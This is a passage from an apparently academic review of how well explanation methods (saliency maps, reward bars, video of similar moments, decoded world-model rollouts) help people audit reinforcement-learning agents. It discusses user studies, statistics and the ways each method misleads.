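The results differed widely between some clips. In one, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or keep going down towards some pellets. Of the people with screenshots, 75% expected her to go for the cherry, as a human player might. Of those with maps, 60% expected her to keep going down, which she did. In another clip, the people with screenshots did better.

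The study shows that replacing the picture with a map is a bad idea, but it doesn't show that the maps added nothing. The maps left out the walls of the maze and made it hard to tell what each object was, so the people who saw them lacked information that the other group had. An auditor would normally have the video and the map side by side, which neither group had for the final frames.

### Reward bars

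Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, did give some people both the picture and the maps. They also tested the reward bars mentioned earlier. To make these, engineers train the network to estimate a separate action value for each type of reward c, and the total is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Suppose an agent in a war game can attack one of two enemy forts. These numbers are also made up.

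| Expected future reward | Attack fort A | Attack fort B |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemy forts | +50 | +40 |
| Destroying enemy forts | +80 | +20 |
| Damaging friendly forts | −70 | −10 |
| Total | +60 | +50 |

An auditor would learn from the totals only that the agent slightly prefers attacking fort A. The bars also show that attacking fort A has a much larger expected loss on the friendly side, but the reward for destroying enemy forts outweighs it. The method works only if the reward has separate types and engineers train the network this way from the start, so an auditor usually can't add it afterwards.

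Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 people who were not computer science students and had never taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. One group saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw reward bars, and a fourth saw the game with both. At the end, the participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

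Only the group with both displays did significantly better than the group with neither. The evidence is stronger for the bars than for the maps. The difference between everyone who had seen bars and everyone who hadn't was significant (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for maps was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.086).

The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent. It predicted heavy penalties for hitting friendly forts even in situations where it would never attack them, because it had sometimes done so at random during training. Only eight people noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. About half of the participants saw bars, so if the bars made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 256. There is weaker evidence that the maps helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, 10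 had seen the maps, but a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Both observations are among four that the researchers picked out of 18 because they looked interesting, so even the result for the bars calls for some caution.

More information could also make predictions less accurate. Before each decision, participants predicted which quarter of the screen the agent would attack. On three of the 14 decisions, people who had both displays were the least accurate of the four groups, and people with neither were the most accurate. Some of those with both tried to consider everything they had seen, while people with neither used simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy".

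The combination was also slow to read. At every decision, showing people both displays added more time than the maps alone and the bars alone added in total. People had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. Those with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups together. An auditor who needed several minutes per decision could study only a handful of moments from an episode.

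Anderson and colleagues told participants that saliency maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which may have encouraged a misreading. The network receives the whole picture at once rather than looking at one part at a time, and a bright area means only that the output was sensitive to a change there.

### Altering the game to check an explanation

Researchers also assume that the bright areas of a saliency map show what the agent is focusing on. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers for claims about agents that relied on saliency maps and found 46 claims in 11 of the papers. All 46 made this assumption, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

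In one of those three, the maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. The researchers put an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent went past without eating it. By contrast, Greydanus and colleagues did not test their explanation of a Pong agent. The map showed that the agent's own paddle mattered and the approaching ball hardly did. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that worked because the opponent was predictable. That may well be right, but Atrey and colleagues list it among the claims made without a supporting experiment.

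Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own. They used versions of two Atari games that let them edit the game's state, such as the position of a brick, and not just the pixels. If an explanation was right, they should be able to predict whether and how an edit would change the saliency map.

The first explanation concerned Breakout, where good players often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind the bricks. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks move. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the whole wall sideways. The tunnel became less bright on the map when they moved the wall left and brighter when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern.

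The brightness therefore depended at least partly on where the tunnel was, so a verdict that the agent "aims at tunnels" would have claimed too much. The agent may still aim at tunnels on the side where it usually digs, if it learned to use them only there.

The second test used Amidar, a game in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure, perhaps because the agent used the score to keep track of where it was in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues edited the display in four ways, for example by freezing it or replacing it with random numbers every few steps. All four edits changed how much reward the agent earned, usually because it died early. But the brightness of the score changed over time in nearly the same way in every version, so an auditor could not have used the maps to tell which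 edits would harm the agent's play most.

The third explanation was that the agent watched out for nearby threats. It came from viewing the maps over several episodes of Amidar, in which enemies seemed to get brighter as they came closer. Atrey and colleagues measured this relationship over 1,000 frames. In the object maps, distance explained at most about 9% of the variation in any enemy's brightness. When they moved the enemies themselves, distance explained less than 1%.

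In this last case, people saw a strong link between distance and brightness that the maps did not contain, probably because they expected a sensible player to take distance into account. A plot of brightness against distance was enough to correct this misreading, without any changes to the game.

### From pixels to causes

Blurring a patch tests whether it affects the network's output, so a bright area shows that the output depends on those pixels in that frame. Auditors usually want to know more, such as whether the agent responded to a tunnel, a nearby enemy or an expected reward.

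The bright area in Breakout contained a gap in the wall and the edges of several bricks, and it was also in a particular part of the screen. A blur changes all of these at once, so a saliency map can't show which one mattered. Shifting the wall keeps the gap but changes its position, so that test could distinguish a response to the gap from a response to that part of the screen.

A blurred frame is also one that the game would never produce. The network was not trained on half-blurred balls, so its output may partly reflect how strange the picture is. Editing the game's state avoids this, because the game then draws an ordinary frame.

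Dark areas are also hard to interpret. Greydanus and colleagues' agents have a memory of earlier frames, but the method blurs only the current one. If an agent's memory already encodes where the ball is going, blurring the ball now may barely change the agent's output. This could explain why the ball is dark in Pong, so the darkness doesn't show that the agent was ignoring the ball.

If a saliency map had highlighted the background for the bookshelf robot described earlier, auditors would have had good reason to suspect that the background was influencing the robot, but they would still have needed to change the background and run the robot again to check.

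### Measuring many maps

Atrey and colleagues still consider saliency maps useful for exploration, as long as another method tests the ideas they suggest. Greydanus and colleagues used them this way on a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent. The maps showed that the ghosts had little influence on its moves, so the researchers looked at how the game gave out rewards and found that being caught carried no penalty. The maps didn't prove that the lack of a penalty caused the poor play. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) likewise treats maps as a starting point for explanations and acknowledges that they have shortcomings.

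Another approach is to measure many maps instead of judging a few by eye. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) label the objects in 50 frames, add up the saliency inside each object and average the results. This gives a profile, such as 60% for the bricks and 15% for the ball. They repeat the measurement on the same frames throughout training, so any change in the profile must come from the network. They mostly use relevance propagation, but their main results for the Atari games also held with gradient and perturbation maps.

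Beylier and colleagues then checked the profiles against the agents' behaviour. In Breakout, agents trained with two algorithms had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, and agents trained with two others had about 20%. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the first group lost nearly all of its reward and the second was largely unaffected. Changing the colour of the score and the outer wall, which had little saliency, made no measurable difference to either group.

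This is better evidence than any of the 46 claims had, because the profile matched which agents would fail and which change would make them fail. It still rests on only four algorithms, and those with high brick saliency also learned differently, by replaying stored experience, which could itself have made them fragile.

A second check used a version of Pong with an extra ball that earned the agent nothing. This ball still had some weight in the agents' saliency profiles. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one of the two balls, it usually went for the one with the larger share of saliency, but it sometimes went for the useless one. Swapping the colours of the balls made no difference. An auditor who looked only at the agents' scores would probably have missed that they sometimes chased the useless ball.

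The third check is less convincing. A simulated arm had to press one of four coloured buttons, and its network gave little weight to the sight of them, perhaps because they were always in the same place. Agents trained with moving buttons gave the sight of them significantly more weight. Beylier and colleagues suggest that the original agents had relied too much on input from their joints. But the agents trained with moving buttons did very badly, averaging about −5 compared with 76 for the original agents. A more direct test would have been to move the buttons for the original agents and see whether they missed.

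Profiles leave people much less room for the imagination that misled them in Amidar, but someone has to choose and label the objects first. A profile with entries for cars and lanes, for example, would not show whether a driving agent reacted to the gap between two cars. A profile also describes an agent's general habits over many frames. An auditor could compare the profile of one flagged episode with the agent's usual profile to look for anything unusual, though Beylier and colleagues did not test this.

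None of these measurements shows whether maps help anyone fix an agent. Rachum and colleagues want to find out by giving a language model a broken agent and one explanation method, such as saliency maps, and asking it to repair the agent. The score is

(repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken)

where each term is the agent's performance. If the broken agent earns 20, a healthy one earns 100 and the repaired one earns 60, the score is 0.5. The language model also attempts each repair without any explanation method, to show how much the method added.

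Rachum and colleagues had no results when they published the plan in August 2026. They predict that, for at least one fault, at least one method will lead to worse repairs than no explanation would, because it will draw attention to a real symptom that didn't cause the problem. The bright score display in Amidar could easily have this effect on someone looking for the reason an agent died. A language model doesn't read a heat map as a person does, so they also suggest interviewing about a dozen programmers to see whether people find the same methods useful.

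## Four displays tested on one task: guessing a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal

Most of the studies above tested one kind of display, each with its own game, question and participants, so their results are hard to compare. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, showed the same 100 people four displays and asked the same question each time: which of four goals is this agent pursuing? (XRL is short for explainable reinforcement learning, the study of ways to explain agents that learn from rewards.)

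### One game, four goals

The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward.

- The dots agent earned 1 point for every dot it ate.
- The pills-and-ghosts agent earned 1 point for every energy pill, which turns the ghosts blue and edible for a while, and 1 for every blue ghost it ate.
- The survival agent earned 0.5 points for every time step it stayed alive.
- The lose-a-life agent lost 0.5 points for every time step it stayed alive, so its best strategy was to get caught quickly.

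A human player might reasonably pursue any of the first three goals. Towers and colleagues added the fourth to test whether people can recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a human player.

The researchers recruited the participants online. Almost all had played the game before, and 61 had never studied or built AI systems. Each person answered four questions with each display, 16 in all. Each question showed one frame of the game and a display for one of the agents, and the person picked the goal they thought the agent had and rated their confidence. The researchers paired every frame with all four agents, so the frame alone did not reveal the goal. Someone who guessed at random, or who always gave the same answer, would be right about 25% of the time.

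Because the researchers had chosen the rewards, they knew the right answers.

### What people saw

The video showed the agent's earlier play. A program turned the frame in question into a short list of numbers, found the most similar frame in the agent's past, and played what came next. The clip therefore showed what the agent had done in a similar situation, which might differ from what it was about to do. An auditor with a complete recording could keep watching to see what the agent actually did next.

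The second display was a chart of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 time steps, with a short summary by the language model GPT-4o. A network usually estimates future reward as a single number, which doesn't show when the rewards will come. If later rewards aren't discounted, a total of 20 over 40 steps could mean 0.5 at every step, as for the survival agent, or 1 at every second step, as for an agent eating dots. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits this estimate into separate predictions.

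The third display was a sentence giving the agent's next move, such as "move right".

The fourth was a saliency map made with SARFA, the method that Puri and colleagues proposed as an improvement on earlier maps. It gives each part of the image the score

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Here Δp is how much the agent's preference for its chosen move falls when the program alters that part. K is close to 1 if the alteration barely affects the agent's preferences among the other moves, and close to 0 if it affects them a lot. The score is low if either Δp or K is low. In the earlier Breakout example, blurring the game score on the screen raised the numbers for all the moves equally, so Δp would be 0 and that part of the map would stay dark.

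### Which goals people recognised

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The figures for individual goals come from counts in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), a doctoral thesis that describes the same study in more detail.

| Display | Dots | Pills and ghosts | Survival | Lose a life | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
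| Video of similar moments | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 | 53.0 |
| Expected rewards, text and chart | 31 | 32 | 26 | 50 | 34.9 |
| Next-action text | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 28.7 |
| Saliency map | 26 | 21 | 27 | 16 | 22.5 |

With the video, 44 of the 100 people got at least three of their four questions right. Between five and nine did with each of the other displays, and about five would have by guessing.

The video worked best for the pills-and-ghosts agent, but slightly more people mistook the dots agent for the pills-and-ghosts agent (46) than identified it correctly (41), probably because an agent on its way to a pill also eats the dots in its path. Adding more reviewers wouldn't fix this kind of error, since the most popular answer was wrong.

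People also had trouble with the lose-a-life agent, perhaps because an agent that runs towards ghosts can look as if it is hunting them. One participant couldn't tell whether an agent had meant to get caught or was just playing badly. This doubt was reasonable, because all four agents occasionally made poor moves.

With the expected-reward display, people did well only on the lose-a-life agent. No other agent had negative expected rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, they did little better than guessing, and they mistook the survival agent for the dots agent more often than they identified it correctly.

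In principle, participants could have told those agents apart by the timing and size of the rewards in the chart. The pills-and-ghosts agent, for example, should expect only one or two rewards in the whole chart. Real predictions are noisier, especially for distant steps, but much of the error probably came from participants misreading the chart. Several said they found it hard to understand.

With next-action text, people recognised the survival agent 46% of the time, but they also chose "survive" for about a third of the questions about other agents, so the 46% overstates how well they could identify it. In 9 of the 20 frames, agents with different goals would have made the same move, so people couldn't tell them apart from the text.

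An auditor would probably care most about catching the agent that is trying to lose. If an answer of "lose a life" is treated as flagging the agent, Towers's counts give a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 8% for the expected-reward chart. The rates for the video were 45% and 10%, so the chart was at least as good for this purpose, although its overall accuracy was much lower. The rates were 26% and 20% for next-action text, and 16% and 20% for saliency maps. The chart would probably be less useful for a faulty agent whose rewards were all positive.

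### Why the saliency maps didn't help

With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People most often mistook the dots agent for the pills-and-ghosts agent, and the pills-and-ghosts and survival agents for each other. For the lose-a-life agent, 37 answers were "eat dots" and 16 were correct.

Towers and colleagues suggest that people and neural networks disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a given goal. If so, even an accurate map would lead people to guess the wrong goal.

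However, the evidence that people consistently misread the maps is weak. If everyone had guessed at random, the most common answer would have been wrong for all four goals about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). A standard test of whether people's answers depended on which agent they were judging gives a p-value of about 0.2. The results are compatible with the simpler explanation that people learned nothing about the goal from the maps.

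That wouldn't be surprising, since the survival agent and the lose-a-life agent both have to react to ghosts, and an accurate map could be bright around the ghosts for both. One participant wasn't sure whether the bright areas were places to escape to or things the agent was interested in.

The maps may also have been inaccurate. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested SARFA on a version of Pac-Man and found that late in the game, when little food was left, it began to associate nearby objects with directions other than the one the agent took. Towers and colleagues tested how well people could use the maps but didn't test how faithful the maps were, so it's unclear how much of the failure was due to the display.

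SARFA had done much better in a chess experiment. Puri and colleagues gave puzzles to 40 experienced players, who solved 72% of them with SARFA maps and 57% without, and were about ten seconds faster with the maps. But the maps highlighted the pieces that mattered for a strong chess program's move, which was a useful hint for players trying to find a good move. In Ms. Pac-Man, people instead had to work out a long-term goal from the influences on a single move.

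### Seeing the future or seeing movement

The two most accurate displays showed something about the agent's future beyond its next move, while the other two covered only that move. The medium alone doesn't explain the ranking, since text was part of the second-best display and made up all of the third. People judging a goal also probably need to see more than one move. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that what a display shows about the future matters more than whether it is a video, a picture or text.

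The support is weaker than the ranking suggests. Without the lose-a-life agent, people were right about 30% of the time with both the expected-reward display and next-action text. The video was still far ahead at 56%, but it was also the only display with movement. The researchers could have separated the effect of movement from that of the clips' content by adding a written description of the same clips. Towers also developed both future-oriented displays, so he had an interest in how they performed.

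The study also doesn't show that video is better than a text log, because the text it tested was a short generated description that didn't include the agent's reasoning or earlier actions.

### Twenty seconds per answer

People spent an average of about 21 seconds on each question, far less than reviewers needed for a text log. They sped up from over 30 seconds on the first question to around 15 on the last. Their accuracy hardly changed, going from 31.7% to 30.7%, probably because nobody told them whether they were right.

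Response times differed detectably between correct and incorrect answers only for next-action text, where correct answers took longer (p = 0.029). Towers and colleagues think people used the extra time to imagine how the move would serve each goal. But with four displays tested, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 11% of the time.

Across people rather than individual answers, the correlation between total time and accuracy was 0.325, so differences in time accounted for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. Some of this correlation may come from people who clicked through without reading, since the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions about each display. Almost everyone who spent more than eight minutes on the 16 questions scored above 35%.

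### Confidence and understanding

People were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, but only 38% of those were right. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers at each confidence level, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Display | Unconfident or very unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar moments | 38 (37) | 49 (92) | 56 (213) | 60 (58) |
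| Expected rewards, text and chart | 35 (88) | 33 (132) | 37 (149) | 35 (31) |
| Next-action text | 33 (51) | 29 (129) | 30 (172) | 21 (48) |
| Saliency map | 18 (97) | 25 (115) | 24 (143) | 24 (45) |

With the video, more confident answers were more often right, though even the most confident were wrong 40% of the time. With next-action text, the most confident answers were the least accurate. This reversal could be due to chance because few answers were at either end of the confidence scale, so it's safer to conclude that confidence didn't predict accuracy with this display.

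A sentence such as "move right" is easy to understand, and people may have mistaken that for understanding the agent. One participant found this display easier because they "knew the intentions", even though the sentence only described a move.

People's ratings of how well they understood the displays were also misleading. On a five-point scale, they gave next-action text 3.50, almost as high as the video's 3.56, although they were right far less often with it. The expected-reward display had the lowest rating, 3.01, despite having the second-highest accuracy. The people who said they understood little or nothing of it were right 42% of the time, compared with 32% for those who said they mostly or completely understood it. (This calculation uses figures from Towers, and the difference could be due to chance.)

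Experience with AI didn't help either. People who had studied or built AI systems were right 33.0% of the time, and the others 36.2%. But none of the participants were trained auditors, and they had only a brief introduction to each display. With practice and feedback, they might have learned to read the reward chart, or at least to recognise when they were guessing. Gyevnar and Towers warn that someone with a strong false belief about an agent may be worse off than someone with no explanation.

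Auditors also have a harder job because they rarely have a list of four possible goals that is sure to include the right one, but they can watch a whole episode and take more than 20 seconds. An audit team could measure its own overconfidence by including some episodes whose verdicts it already knows and comparing each reviewer's confidence with their accuracy. It should make this comparison separately for each display, since a reviewer whose confidence tracks their accuracy with video may be overconfident with a chart.

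## Decoded imagined rollouts from world models

A decoded imagined rollout shows movement and covers more than the agent's next move, as the video in the Ms. Pac-Man study did. But the video showed real events, while the rollout shows a prediction that the agent may never have used when it acted.

### From a camera image to a predicted picture

The encoder E, the dynamics model P and the decoder D together produce the next picture in the film. If o_t is the camera image at time t, z_t its latent state and a_t the action, the steps are:

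z_t = E(o_t)

ẑ_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t)

ô_{t+1} = D(ẑ_{t+1})

The hats mark predictions. (The equations leave out the earlier frames or running memory that many models also use.)

For the following step, the dynamics model starts from its own prediction:

ẑ_{t+2} = P(ẑ_{t+1}, a_{t+1})

No new camera image corrects an imagined rollout, so small errors can add up. If an object moves 10 pixels per step and the model predicts 11, the predicted object is 5 pixels out of place after five steps. The decoder can draw it just as sharply there as in the right place, so a sharp picture isn't a sign of an accurate prediction.

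A decoded picture can be wrong because the encoder dropped an object, the dynamics model moved it wrongly, or the decoder drew it badly. A decoder error usually doesn't affect what the agent did, because most agents choose actions from latent states rather than pictures.

### Whether the agent used the rollout

Some agents plan at run time. They predict the results of several possible action sequences, pick one that scores well, carry out the start of it and plan again. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) describes TD-MPC2 as working this way. TD-MPC2 has no decoder, so an auditor who wants pictures of its plans has to train one.

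DreamerV3 uses imagined rollouts to train its policy. At run time, the policy chooses an action directly from the current latent state, without predicting where the action will lead. DreamerV3's decoder can easily turn an imagined rollout into a video, but the video doesn't show a plan the agent had when it acted, even if it looks like one. The video also isn't a record of the agent's training, because the world model was usually still changing while the policy learned from it.

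An auditor has to find out how the particular agent was set up during the flagged episode, because a system's name doesn't show which kind it is. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model based on the later Dreamer 4 and used it to plan at run time. Conversely, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, ran TD-MPC2 with its learned controller.

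Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also show that an agent can do well while its world model predicts badly. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards on simple simulated tasks, although their predicted latent states were often inaccurate after a few steps. In examples from CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, the predictions of models trained on images diverged from the real motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. The researchers tested the predictions on episodes with random actions, so the models may be more accurate in situations their agents normally reach. Still, if an agent succeeds despite wrong predictions, those predictions are a poor explanation of its success.

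### A decoder added afterwards

Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, built a controller that does plan at run time. It uses LeWorldModel, an existing world model that turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 192 numbers and has no decoder. The controller receives three recent frames and an image of the goal, and then works as follows:

1. It proposes five blocks of five actions each.
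2. The world model predicts the latent state after each block.
3. The controller compares these predictions with the latent state of the goal image and revises the plan. It does this three times.
4. It carries out the first block and starts again with new images.

The original plan and its three revisions involve 20 predicted latent states, few enough for an auditor to look at all of them. The search method that Bansal and colleagues used for comparison involves 45,000 per plan, so an auditor could look at the chosen plan but only a tiny sample of the rejected ones.

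Bansal and colleagues later trained decoders for two tasks. In TwoRooms, an agent must go through a doorway to reach a target. In PushT, it must push a T-shaped block to a given position and angle. The decoders do not affect the controller, and the researchers use them only to inspect it.

To separate decoding errors from prediction errors, they put three rows of pictures side by side:

- The "actual" row shows the real frames, o.
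- The "re-encoded" row shows D(E(o)), the real frames after encoding and decoding, with no prediction involved.
- The "imagined" row shows D(ẑ), the decoded predictions.

If the re-encoded row matches the actual row but the imagined row doesn't, the prediction is probably wrong. If the re-encoded row is already blurry, blur in the imagined row isn't evidence that the world model predicted badly.

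The researchers trust the TwoRooms pictures because the re-encoded frames are almost identical to the real ones. They measure this with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE)

MSE is the average squared pixel error, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. The TwoRooms decoder reached 54.8 dB on episodes it had not trained on, a typical pixel error of about 0.2% of the brightness range.

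High scores are easier to reach when most of the picture never changes. Based on the published errors, showing the same average image every time would score about 27 dB on TwoRooms. The decoder's squared error was 324 times smaller than the average image's, so the decoder must also be drawing the parts that move.

On PushT, the decoder's squared error was only 3.7 times smaller than that of the average image (about 29 dB against 23 dB). Its re-encoded frames are visibly blurry, so Bansal and colleagues use them to see roughly where the block and the agent are, and don't treat blur as evidence about the world model. An easier test gave a factor of 7.1, but it held back individual frames, so the decoder had probably trained on nearly identical neighbours of the test frames.

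The three-row comparison has two weaknesses. Bansal and colleagues attribute every difference between the actual and re-encoded rows to the decoder, but the encoder may have discarded the missing detail. The decoder was also trained on latent states of real images, so it might draw a predicted latent state badly even if it redraws real frames perfectly. A good re-encoded row therefore doesn't completely rule out decoder errors in the predicted frames.

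In their TwoRooms example, the prediction is accurate for the first block. After that, the imagined agent is stuck at the wall, while the real one goes through the doorway and finishes just close enough to the target to succeed. An auditor who saw only the imagined row would have expected the agent to fail. Bansal and colleagues attribute such errors to the model's tendency to move agents through walls, but that doesn't fit this example, where the imagined agent stops. In the PushT example, the prediction gets worse gradually, but the imagined T-shaped block stays close to the real one throughout.

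Auditors can miss a failure even when the rollouts are accurate. Bansal and colleagues first trained the controller to be at the goal at the end of each five-block plan. When it replanned after every block, each new plan gave it another five blocks to get there. Every plan ended near the goal, so a video of any plan would have looked fine, but the agent often never reached the goal. It succeeded in 52% of 50 PushT episodes, compared with 88% when it carried out whole plans.

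They found the cause by plotting the predicted distance to the goal after each block. Even when the goal was one block away, the plan took all five blocks to reach it. They retrained the controller to reach the goal as quickly as the training data showed was possible, and its success rate with constant replanning rose to 94%. An auditor could catch this problem by comparing successive plans to see whether the planned arrival gets closer.

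### Objects that disappear from the picture

The encoder's role is clearer in LeWAM, a robot controller by Hegde and colleagues. Like LeWorldModel, it is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Such models learn by predicting the latent states of later images instead of their pixels, so training does less to preserve details that don't help with the prediction.

Hegde and colleagues added distractors that did not affect the task, such as a moving dot and a sliding bar in PushT and two wobbling grey boxes in Lift, where a robot arm picks up a cube. They then trained a decoder on the finished model. In the decoded PushT rollouts, the T-shaped block is in the right place but its angle is blurry, and the distractors are almost entirely missing. In Lift, the boxes are either missing or in the wrong place.

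A separate test supports the idea that the latent state had left the distractors out. The researchers fitted a simple formula to predict the positions of objects from the latent state, and measured its success with R², the share of the variation that the formula explains. For the PushT distractors R² was 0, compared with 0.81 for the agent and the block. A model trained to reproduce pixels scored 0.79 on the same distractors. (A more complicated formula might have found some trace of them in LeWAM's latent state.)

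Hegde and colleagues blame the decoder for the misplaced boxes. That is plausible, because a decoder that has learned to draw boxes but has no information about their position may put them in likely places. An auditor who saw such a box might wrongly conclude that the robot was avoiding it.

An object missing from the picture may be one the agent needed. In Lift, R² was only 0.42 even for the robot and the cube, so the latent state was also imprecise about things that mattered. Without a test like this, an auditor who finds a cup missing from the picture can't tell whether the encoder dropped it or the decoder failed to draw it.

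Planning can also make rollouts misleading. When Hegde and colleagues let a planner search freely over actions, it succeeded in only 3–8% of episodes on average, whichever world model it used. They conclude that the planner had found action sequences that reached the goal only in the model's mistaken predictions. A planner picks the rollout with the best score, and prediction errors can raise that score. The decoded rollout that an auditor sees may therefore be less accurate than the model's predictions usually are, with errors that make the chosen plan look good.

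The planner did much better when the researchers limited it to actions that LeWAM's policy might produce. It then succeeded in 98%, 79% and 87% of episodes on three of the tasks.

### Three ways a convincing rollout goes wrong

Hansen and Wang call a rollout a "hallucination" when it looks plausible but doesn't match what would really happen. They trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and describe three kinds of hallucination, each with a signal meant to warn of it. The maze and Pong examples are theirs, but the robot arm example is hypothetical.

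| Failure | Example | Warning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reconstruction | The model redraws an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data. | The latent state changes a lot when a program decodes it and encodes the picture again. |
| Ignored actions | A robot arm moves the same way in the film whether the command is left or right. | The prediction keeps changing during the last steps of its calculation. |
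| Diverging scene | After a point in Pong, the ball jumps back into play. | Repeating the prediction with different random noise gives different results. |

The signal for wrong reconstruction is

u = ‖ẑ − E(D(ẑ))‖

which is the distance between the predicted latent state and the one recovered from its picture. For ignored actions, the signal relies on how this model makes a prediction, by starting from noise and removing it in several steps. Hansen and Wang divide all three signals by how much the scene normally changes, because fast scenes would otherwise always look suspicious.

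Across about 9,000 held-out rollouts, each of the three signals had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value with how bad the rollout actually was. This is strong enough to help an auditor decide which rollouts to distrust. But because all three signals track the same overall error, a high reading doesn't reliably identify the kind of failure.

Auditors can check for two of the failures more directly. They can find a wrong reconstruction by decoding the current frame, before the model has predicted anything, and comparing it with the camera image. To test whether the model ignores actions, Hansen and Wang give it actions from other episodes and divide the resulting error by the error with the right actions. They treat a ratio below 1.1 as a sign that the model ignores actions.

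The model did badly on ten tasks that weren't in its training data. Its reconstructions scored about 17 dB, compared with 38 dB on a set of familiar tasks, and the action ratio was only 1.12. Its rollouts were 12 dB worse than repeating the last real frame. After further training on 50 episodes of human play per task, the action ratio rose to 2.42 and the rollouts were about 4 dB better than the repeated frame. Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination mostly comes from gaps in the training data. If so, decoded rollouts will tend to be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where flagged episodes are also likely to occur.

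*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that also marks where in the picture the error is. The detector learns from real episodes which latent states can follow which, and gives high scores to predicted states that seem impossible. Given one accurate and one inaccurate prediction, it scored the inaccurate one higher 80% of the time in the Wall environment and 69% in PointMaze. It was better at locating errors in the picture in PointMaze than in Wall, because PointMaze errors are concentrated around the small moving agent.

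The detector doesn't take the action into account, so the score could stay low if a robot turned left and the model predicted a believable right turn. Alrasheed and colleagues tried a separate check of whether the prediction fitted the action, but it did no better than chance.

### Plausible pictures with the wrong effect

An auditor may want to know whether a world model correctly predicts what an action will change. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested this on Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Vakalis started the simulator and the world model from the same state, changed the robot's actions in the same way in both, and compared how the changes affected its speed five steps later.

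The test has three stages. First, a simple formula has to recover the current speed from the latent state of a real image. Then a similar formula has to detect the effect of the actions in the latent states of real images from five steps later. Vakalis applies the formula to the predicted latent states only if both of these stages succeed. Otherwise, information that was never in the latent state could be mistaken for a failure of the prediction.

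The next table gives R² for each stage. In the last two columns, a score of 0 is about as good as predicting that the actions have no effect, and a negative score is worse. In the Finger Spin task, which involves spinning a hinged object, the measured speed is that of the hinge.

| Task and world model | Current speed | Effect, from real outcome | Effect, from predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
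| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 versions) | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

For LeWorldModel on Cheetah, the latent state contained the current speed, but the predicted effects of actions were much less accurate than predicting no effect. For example, if one change to the actions raises the speed by 1, another lowers it by 1, and the model predicts a rise of 2 for both, the squared errors add up to 1² + 3² = 10. Predicting no effect would give 1² + 1² = 2, so R² is 1 − 10/2 = −4, which is within the range in the table.

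Vakalis found that the predicted effects on speed were about 1.7 to 2.6 times too large and almost unrelated to the real ones. But the predicted change in the latent state as a whole had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 with the real change (1 would mean the same direction). A decoded rollout could therefore look right while being wrong about the one quantity an auditor cares about.

The failure was milder with PreJEPA, which predicted almost no effect instead of a wrong one. On Finger Spin, only one of the three versions of LeWorldModel did worse than predicting no effect. In all 11 cases, the predicted outcome was still a worse guide than the real outcome, as one would expect of any imperfect model. The Cheetah measurement is also fairly weak, because even the real outcomes showed little of the effect. Vakalis tested only one quantity per task, five steps ahead.

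Speed may be especially hard to predict from images. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recovered positions from latent states more accurately than speeds, and found that models trained on images did much worse on speed than models that received speed directly. A single decoded frame doesn't show speed, so an auditor has to judge it from the differences between frames.

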